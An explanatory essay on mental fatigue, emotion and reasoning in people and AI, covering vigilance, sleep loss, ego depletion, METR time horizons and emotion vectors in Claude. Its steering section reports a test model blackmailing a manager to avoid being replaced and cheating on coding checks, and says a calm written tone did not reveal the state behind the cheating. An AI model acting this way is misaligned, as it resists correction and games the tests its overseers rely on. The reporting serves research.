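where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose someone starts by detecting 84 per cent of signals, with false alarms on 2.3 per cent of other events. Their sensitivity is 1 − (−2) = 3. Later they detect only 69 per cent. If their false alarms have dropped to 0.6 per cent, their sensitivity is 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3, so they see as well as before but have become more cautious. If their false alarms are still at 2.3 per cent, their sensitivity has fallen to 2.5.

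These two cases differ by fewer than two false alarms per hundred events, a difference that is hard to detect in an experiment. Researchers have disagreed since 1963, when one team found greater caution and another found lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that people stop watching for a while. Someone who daydreams for a tenth of the session will miss about a tenth of the signals, no matter how good their eyesight is.

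### Two weeks of short nights

Lack of sleep has a larger and more lasting effect. In a study published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues tested 48 healthy adults. Three groups were allowed eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks, and a fourth went without sleep for three days. In the main test, participants pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared, and a response that took longer than half a second counted as a lapse.

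Lapses in attention increased day after day in the groups that slept six or four hours a night. By the end, these groups did about as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. Yet they felt only slightly sleepier than they had after the first few short nights, so they were poor judges of their own condition.

Later research supports both findings. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses increased 2.7 times as fast in the second week as in the first for people on five hours a night, while the rate hardly changed for people on six and a half hours. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several studies in which people felt clearly sleepier after the first short night but only modestly sleepier after that.

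### A day of hard thinking

In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues looked for a chemical trace of mental fatigue. For a little over six hours, one group did demanding tasks that involved remembering letters and switching between rules, while another group did easy versions. *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022) summarises the brain scans. The hard-task group had more glutamate, a substance neurons use to signal, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control attention and behaviour. Glutamate levels in a visual area did not differ between the groups. The hard-task group also became more inclined to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

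Wiehler and colleagues proposed that glutamate builds up outside brain cells, where it can be toxic, and that the brain avoids further effort while it clears the excess. This is plausible but unproven. The experiment had only 40 participants, and the scanner measures all the glutamate in a region, most of which is inside cells. Higher glutamate also isn't always linked to less effort. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* examined another part of the frontal cortex and found that people with intermediate glutamate levels were the most willing to do mental work.

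Fatigue can also make choices less consistent without pushing them in one direction. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) had one group do 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while a control group watched relaxing videos. The fatigued group's preferences about risk became less stable.

### Ego depletion

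For years the best-known theory of mental fatigue was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes instead later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those allowed the biscuits.

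A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group 67 per cent of the time.

In 2016 Hagger coordinated a replication of the ego-depletion effect, in which using self-control on one task worsens performance on the next. It involved 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Participants first pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter "e", but the depleted group had to refrain if another vowel was nearby. Both groups then did a second task that required concentration. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.15. With an effect of 0.04, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group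 about 51 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

Baumeister reasonably objected that the first task was too weak, because people had never formed the habit they were supposed to resist. But a second large replication in 36 laboratories, using procedures that supporters of the theory helped choose, found an effect size of only 0.06. The earlier average was probably inflated because journals were more likely to publish positive results. These replications tested a few minutes of self-control, so they do not cast doubt on the effects of lost sleep or a full day's work.

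### The parole judges

In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end. News reports and popular books took this as proof that judges deny more requests when they are tired or hungry.

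The order of the cases was not random, however. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with one. On those averages, the order alone could produce a drop of about 20 percentage points even if the judges never tired, though this is much less than the 65-point drop. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they allowed for lawyers.

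Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that the timing of breaks could account for more of the fall in favourable rulings towards the end of a session. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who doesn't want to start a long case just before lunch will tend to finish the session with short ones, which are mostly refusals.

The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. The psychologist Daniel Lakens pointed out that it is about two standard deviations, far larger than almost any psychological influence on behaviour. If hunger affected everyone that strongly, people would notice the consequences at work and on the roads before lunch. The judges may have tired a little, but these data cannot show how much.

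### An empty tank or a better use of time

Ego depletion assumes that effort uses something up. In 2013 Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth, Joseph Kable and Justus Myers proposed that the feeling of effort is a signal about lost opportunities. The mental processes that control attention and working memory can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for one task means not using them for another. On this account, a task feels tiring when

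value of the best alternative > value of continuing

Someone checking invoices may feel much more strain with a phone on the desk than in an empty waiting room, even though the invoices are equally hard. The urge to switch to something else grows as the work becomes less rewarding.

Mackworth's telephone call fits this account better than the idea that a mental resource runs out, because a phone call does not replenish a resource. The account explains less clearly why the feeling of fatigue should grow over a day in which neither the work nor the alternatives change. The effects of sleep loss are even harder to explain as a matter of priorities, because sleep-deprived people lapse in a test that lasts only minutes, even when they are trying to do well.

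The two kinds of theory can also be combined. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, suggest that the brain has a limited supply of energy, stored as glycogen in the cells that support neurons, and conserves it by reducing effort long before it runs out. Their model allows for people working harder when the reward is higher and thinking less well when blood sugar is very low.

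If fatigue comes from depleting a resource, a machine with a steady supply of electricity should not tire. An overheated processor slows down, but it still gives the same answers.

If fatigue is a signal to do something else, a machine could benefit from a similar signal. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, can waste hours on a repair that isn't working. It needs a way to estimate whether another attempt is worth the effort, as in the theory of rational metareasoning that Griffiths applies to people. But continuing a task often displaces less other work for a machine than for a person, because the machine's owner can start a second copy to do the other job.

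### When the context fills up

Using a language model doesn't wear out its parameters, and every new conversation starts from the same state. Its performance can still decline within one conversation or task, because the context fills up with text and the model has to find the relevant parts.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how accurately 26 models answered questions about documents as the context grew longer. When it grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points. Three of Meta's Llama models lost more than 25 points, while one other model did not become less accurate. Many models also invented more answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of made-up answers to questions about things not in the documents rose from 42 to 54 per cent.

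The decline can be abrupt. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that in reading tests, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones stayed at about 0.55, then fell to 0.3 once the text passed a certain length. By contrast, *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Opus models lose only 1 to 2 per cent per 100,000 tokens, but this is based on about 60 of the author's own working sessions, and nobody has confirmed it independently.

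In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on tasks such as programming and summarising. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average when they split the instructions across several messages, and models had difficulty with as few as two messages. The models tended to guess the missing details early and stick to the guess. When they received the same pieces together in one message, they did nearly as well as with the original instructions.

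These declines depend on what is in the context, not on how long the model has been working. A model that receives a long document all at once has the same difficulty as one that builds up the same text over a day. A week's pause would not help the model, whereas a break helped Mackworth's observers without erasing anything they knew. The usual remedy is to give a fresh copy of the model a summary of the work so far, but the summary may leave out something important, as notes can at a hospital shift change.

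### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how performance changes with the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity first do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

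chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR also uses the curve to find the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80 per cent.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model can work before it breaks down. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

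### A test for tiredness

Long tasks would be harder even for an agent that never tired, since they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, an idea that the philosopher Toby Ord applied to METR's data in 2025. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

To find the 80 per cent horizon, set this equal to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.322h

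For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27.

In METR's results, Claude's 80 per cent horizon is further from its 50 per cent horizon than it would be under a constant risk of failure, whereas fatigue should bring the two closer together. A tired agent makes most of its mistakes late, which leaves short tasks relatively safe. If the risk grew in proportion to the time already worked, the chance of success would be 0.5^((t/h)²), where t is the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. With h at 289 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon would be 289 × √0.322, or 164 minutes.

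The same happens with other models. The GPT-5 figures below come from a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the figures for the newer set of tasks come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | METR's tasks | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon at constant risk | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | older set | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older set | 289 | 93 | 27 |
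| Claude Opus 4.5 | newer set | 294 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | newer set | 354 | 114 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | newer set | 720 | 232 | 70 |

The likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a machine. In a simple example, half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a horizon of 20 hours. Within each kind, the risk of failure stays constant over time, so the agent does not tire. The 50 per cent horizon for the mixture is 194 minutes, which would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 62 minutes if the overall risk were constant. The actual figure is 41 minutes, because the hard tasks cause failures even when they are short.

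In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 1 task in 32.

This is stronger evidence than the gaps in the table, because the measured horizons are imprecise. On the newer tasks, the 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 minutes that a constant risk would predict. The test also can't rule out a slight decline hidden by differences between tasks. To look for one, researchers could put the same small job near the start of some long runs and near the end of others.

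Figures from real work show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 0.46², or 21 per cent, on the longer tasks. However, researchers may delegate a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

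### How far the horizons reach

The time horizons METR measures have grown exponentially. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

The estimates were already uncertain before that. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent.

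Equal multiples on the scale may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for machines, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty hardly changes with length, a small difference in the success rate also changes the horizon a lot, which may be why Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes between the two sets of tasks while its 50 per cent horizon barely changed.

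Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's tasks cover only software work and that 50 per cent success is a low bar. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the human sample small and biased and the tasks unrealistic. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in that computers score them, no other agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. It also compares its human experts to new employees, who take longer than people who already know the project.

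Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company figures that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate at about four hours. Part of the gap is because a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but adjusting for this would raise OpenAI's figure to at most 160 minutes.

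In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that requires judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a weakness that can show up in the first minute of work.

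## Emotion as a limit and as an aid to thinking

People often count emotion, like fatigue, as a human weakness that machines lack. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, argue that people handle emotional situations less well when tired or in a bad mood, whereas a system like ChatGPT can perform at its best every time. A stronger claim is that machines reason better than people because they have no feelings. That would be true only if feelings made human reasoning worse overall and machines had nothing that works like feelings.

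### Anxiety and mood

Anxious people tend to do slightly worse on tests of working memory. In 2016 Tim Moran combined 177 samples, totalling about 22,000 people, and found a difference of a third of a standard deviation. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen anxious person would do worse than a randomly chosen calm one about 59 per cent of the time. Worries may take up some of the working memory the task needs, but poor working memory could also make people anxious.

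Experiments can separate these explanations by making the same people anxious at some times and not at others, usually with the threat of an electric shock. In a 2006 study by Alexander Shackman and colleagues, the threat impaired memory for locations but not for words. In 2012 Katherine Vytal and colleagues asked people whether each letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. The threat impaired performance on the two easier versions but not on the hardest. The hardest version also made people less anxious, perhaps because a demanding task leaves less room for worry.

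Emotions can also affect decisions that have nothing to do with their cause, and psychologists call these emotions incidental. In a 2013 study by Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber, people who had watched a sad film clip became more impatient for money. To avoid a three-month wait, the typical sad participant accepted 13 to 34 per cent less than the typical participant in a neutral mood.

Some well-known effects of mood are less well established. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people phoned on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people phoned on rainy days, unless the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Larger studies published in 2017 found much weaker effects of mood on life satisfaction.

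In their review of this research, *Emotion and Decision Making* (2015), Lerner, Li and two colleagues concluded that emotions have strong and predictable effects on decisions, some harmful and some useful. The effects depend on the emotion; for example, fear makes people see more risk, while anger makes them see less. An emotion caused by the decision itself can be informative. Someone who feels anxious about a risky investment may have noticed a real danger.

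### Mice and the Yerkes-Dodson law

The original experiment behind the Yerkes-Dodson law measured neither arousal nor emotion, yet textbooks often present the law as a relationship between arousal and performance. They draw it as an upside-down U, with people performing best at moderate arousal and worse when bored or very stressed.

*The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908) describes an experiment in which 40 mice were trained to enter a white passage instead of a black one. A mouse that tried the black passage got an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials a day until it made no mistakes for three days in a row. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and made the task harder or easier by changing how much the passages differed in brightness.

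| Difficulty | Shock strengths tested | Mice at each strength | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3 | 4 | the middle one, about 300 units |
| Easy | 5 | 4 | the strongest, 420 units |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | the second weakest, 195 units |

Yerkes and Dodson had expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until they caused injury. On the easy task, stronger shocks did speed up learning, with no peak in the middle. On the hard task, mice learned fastest at a middle strength, but only two mice received each strength of shock. Even if strength had made no difference, one of the two middle strengths would have come out best about half the time.

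*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) traces how this result became a single curve. In the 1950s Donald Hebb and other psychologists drew the upside-down U without mentioning the mice, and later writers named it after Yerkes and Dodson. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* (2025) also criticises the single curve for leaving out the difficulty of the task.

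About 50 years after the mouse experiments, Peter Broadhurst found some further support for the role of difficulty when he trained rats to escape from under water. The most stressed rats learned the easy version well, but moderately stressed rats did best on the hard one. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that strong emotion narrows attention to fewer cues. That helps a driver who has to brake for a child, but it could hinder one who has to watch several lanes and a traffic light.

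Vytal's experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because the threat of a shock impaired the easier versions of the task. Diamond and colleagues accept that researchers have no objective way to define difficulty, which makes the law hard to test. They also point out that the single curve can't explain why people remember some frightening events vividly for decades.

A program without feelings can show the same pattern. *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing* describes a computer model of the visual system. The researchers varied the model's gain, which is how strongly the whole system responds to its input. The model performed best at high gain on easy tasks and at medium gain on hard ones. The pattern may therefore come partly from how a system processes signals, in which case a machine could have the same limit.

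### Why an agent needs interruptions

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that emotion solves a problem any busy agent faces. He described the nervous system as a processor that works on one thing at a time but has to serve many needs in an unpredictable world. It therefore needs a way to stop working on a goal, for instance when the result is good enough or time is up. It also needs an interrupt system that lets urgent needs break in, and Simon thought this system had the properties people usually attribute to emotion. For example, someone absorbed in a book who smells smoke feels alarmed and stops reading.

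Checking every need at regular intervals would take up much of an agent's time. If an agent had 20 needs and took ten seconds to check each one, it would have to spend 200 of every 300 seconds checking to notice any emergency within five minutes. An interrupt system uses simple detectors that run in the background and stop the main work only when something seems urgent.

Even a well-designed danger detector will give many false alarms. If stopping to look takes one minute and missing a real danger does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 1,000. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. Much of the anxiety that disrupts people's work could therefore come from a system that is useful overall, though it is probably too sensitive in some people.

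Simon's argument applies to machines with several goals and limited time, but it doesn't show that they need feelings. Ordinary computer processors already interrupt one program to deal with something more urgent, such as a key press. Some psychologists think fatigue is a similar signal to switch to something else.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought emotion also helps people choose between options. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion and made disastrous decisions about work and money.

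Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links it to a bodily reaction, such as sweating or a tight stomach. The reaction returns when the person considers a similar choice, and it steers them away before they have analysed every consequence. On this account, Elliot could list the consequences of a choice, but none of them felt good or bad.

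Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. A player receives $2,000 in play money and sees four decks of cards. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss. The player turns over one card at a time from any deck, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win on each card | Total losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
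| A | $100 | $1,250, over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on one card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, on one card | +$250 |

Most healthy players prefer decks A and B at first and gradually move to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to A and B. The researchers also measured the players' sweating. Both groups sweated more after a win or a loss, but only healthy players began to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck.

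In a 1997 study with ten healthy players and six patients, researchers repeatedly stopped the game to ask the players what they knew. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from them, before they could explain why. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked 20 healthy players to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. Their good choices therefore didn't require an unconscious bodily signal, and the sweating could have resulted from knowing that a deck was risky.

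Damasio's group replied that the hypothesis doesn't require the signals to be unconscious, and that conscious knowledge had not helped the three patients. That is a fair reply, but the patients' main difficulty may have been changing their minds. The bad decks look better at first, since the first loss in deck B comes on the ninth card. A player who starts to prefer that deck has to give up the preference later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved the losses to the beginning in 2005, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

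The role of the body is even less certain. In a 2004 study, people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that greatly reduces reactions such as sweating and a faster heartbeat, did well on the task. Damasio allows that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without the body, which makes his hypothesis harder to test.

The patients do show that someone can keep a high IQ and lose the ability to make good decisions, one of several abilities that IQ tests largely omit. Choosing well requires a way to value options quickly and to revise those values after bad results. The evidence doesn't show that this must involve the body or a feeling. A chess program does something similar when it scores positions and stops examining moves that lead to bad ones.

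### Recognising emotion

Recognising an emotion, having an internal state that functions like it, and feeling it are three different things. A doctor can recognise panic in a patient while staying calm, and a baby can feel distress without being able to name it. Research on language models so far provides evidence about recognition and internal states, but not about whether the models feel anything.

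Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six language models available in late 2024, including ChatGPT-4. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | the most effective action in an upsetting situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
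| STEU | the emotion a situation would probably cause, or its cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | the two emotions that a character feels | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | two thoughts that one would have after a setback at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | a response to someone else's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

Memorised answers may have helped the models on the first three tests, since the questions are available online. But the models had their largest leads on the last two, and the questions in the regulation test are under copyright. Memorised answers are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though this doesn't rule them out.

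People's low score on the regulation test is harder to interpret. Test-takers say what they would think in a situation, such as when a boss criticises them unfairly, and get points for helpful thoughts. Someone who admits that they would brood loses points even if they know that brooding doesn't help. A model has no boss and no habit of brooding, so its score reflects only how well it can identify the thoughts that are supposed to help. The tests also use psychological theory to define some correct answers, and the models' training data probably included that theory.

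ChatGPT-4 could also write new versions of the tests. When 467 people took both versions, they scored an average of 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new ones, but the differences were much larger on some tests. People scored 69 per cent on the original STEM and 93 per cent on the new version, while on GEMOK-Blends they scored 68 per cent on the original and 47 per cent on the new version.

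### What distressing text does to a model

Text can change a model's answers in ways that resemble a change of mood. Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a human anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The model scored about 31 at first and 68 after it read stories about traumatic events. When the researchers followed the stories with relaxation exercises, the score fell to 44.

The story was still in the model's context when it answered the questionnaire, and a system trained to continue text may give anxious answers after a frightening story because they fit. The experiment also didn't test whether the model's reasoning got worse. An earlier study by Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues looked beyond the anxiety questionnaire and found that GPT-3.5 showed more social bias after writing about anxiety-inducing topics.

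The emotion in a user's question can affect newer models too. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared questions from patients who feared that a bulging artery in the brain would burst with questions from patients who feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with sympathy in 85 per cent of its answers to the first group and 40 per cent of those to the second. It opened with its recommendation in 4.5 per cent of its answers to the first group and 30 per cent of those to the second. Some of this may be good bedside manner, and the two groups also expressed different concerns.

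### Emotion inside a language model

Anthropic's researchers looked for emotion in the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, first had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion they then calculated

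emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity for all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking a painkiller, the vector for "terrified" was more active at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000.

A vector could track emotion without affecting what the model does. To check this, the researchers added vectors to the model's activity as it worked, a technique called steering:

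new activity = old activity + strength × typical size of activity × direction of the vector

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly asked the model which of two activities it preferred and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77 per cent of the time against an activity that had been its equal. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. Steering may have changed the model's choices by changing how it understood the descriptions.

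Steering also changed how often the model behaved badly. In one test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it will be replaced and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. (The final version too often recognised the situation as a test.)

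In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, but it could cheat by writing a program that passed the checks without solving the problem. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly increased. In one example of cheating with the vector increased, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion, so a calm tone is not good evidence that such a state is absent.

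These states could help or hinder the model, much as emotions do in people. When the "angry" vector was strongly increased, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage for blackmail. Suppressing "nervous" made the model blackmail more often and show fewer moral doubts, so nervousness seems to have restrained it. Increasing "loving" made the model too willing to agree with users' false beliefs, while reducing it made the model harsh.

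Random disruption probably doesn't explain these results, because adding and removing a vector usually had opposite effects. But Anthropic was studying its own model, and the blackmail and coding tests were artificial. Independent work supports the broader finding that steering can change emotional behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found such effects in models with as few as 124 million parameters. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built steering vectors for six emotions, and *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reported that steering worked even in Hindi, the language where it was weakest.

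A person who has just had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The emotion vectors in Claude instead followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next words, and the same vectors represented the emotions of users and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign that the assistant had a lasting mood of its own, though their method could have missed one. The model can still reactivate an emotion by drawing on earlier text.

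Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them. The same method could find a vector for hunger, but that would not mean the model was hungry. Some theories hold that emotion requires a body, in which case a language model has no emotions. Theories that define emotion by what it does could count some of these states as emotions, but would still leave open whether the model feels anything.

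## Whether learning from people caps a machine at their level

Language models get most of what they know, including their concepts of emotion, from text that people wrote. Some people therefore make the imitation argument, that a system trained only to reproduce what people produce can at best do as well as the best of them.

Under certain assumptions this is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine k experts who answer the same questions, and a model that learns to give each answer exactly as often as the experts do. If the experts' average scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the model's score is

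R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

A machine that perfectly imitates a group of experts scores their average, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the machine scores 60 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the model gives answers in the same proportions as the experts, that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, that the model gets only the kinds of questions the experts answered, and that it learns only from examples. Language models can violate all four assumptions, and each violation gives them a way to outperform every person they learned from, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence.

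### Averaging out errors

Suppose three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three people answer yes-or-no questions independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 such people would be right 92 per cent of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three people are each right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35 per cent of the time.

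A language model can take this kind of vote through a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible next token a probability p, and the software then picks a token with a chance proportional to

p^(1/temperature)

At a temperature of 1, the model gives answers in the proportions it learned. If 70 per cent of writers answered a question correctly and the other 30 per cent all gave the same wrong answer, the model is right 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84 per cent at 0.5. Near 0 it almost always gives the more common answer, which amounts to a majority vote of everyone in the training data.

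Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out players rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned from moves written as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

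At a temperature near 0, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent of the points in a match. The improvement came mostly from a few decisive positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning for the model with the lowest cap by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the most common move is usually a decent one.

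The model with a cap of 1500, however, did not outperform its best teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote corrects fewer of them. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the cap rose, but three data sets are weak evidence. None of the models got clearly past 1500, so that may be as well as a model of this size can play without being shown the board.

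### Finding the right expert

Averaging fails when most people share a misconception. A model can still learn the right answer if people who know a subject write more about it than people who don't. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection.

Take a lawyer who is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about medicine 30 per cent of the time, and a doctor with the opposite strengths. Each is right 60 per cent of the time overall. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates them is also right 60 per cent of the time. But if each writes 90 per cent of the texts in their own field, the model's accuracy is

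0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The model now outperforms both of them, even at a temperature of 1.

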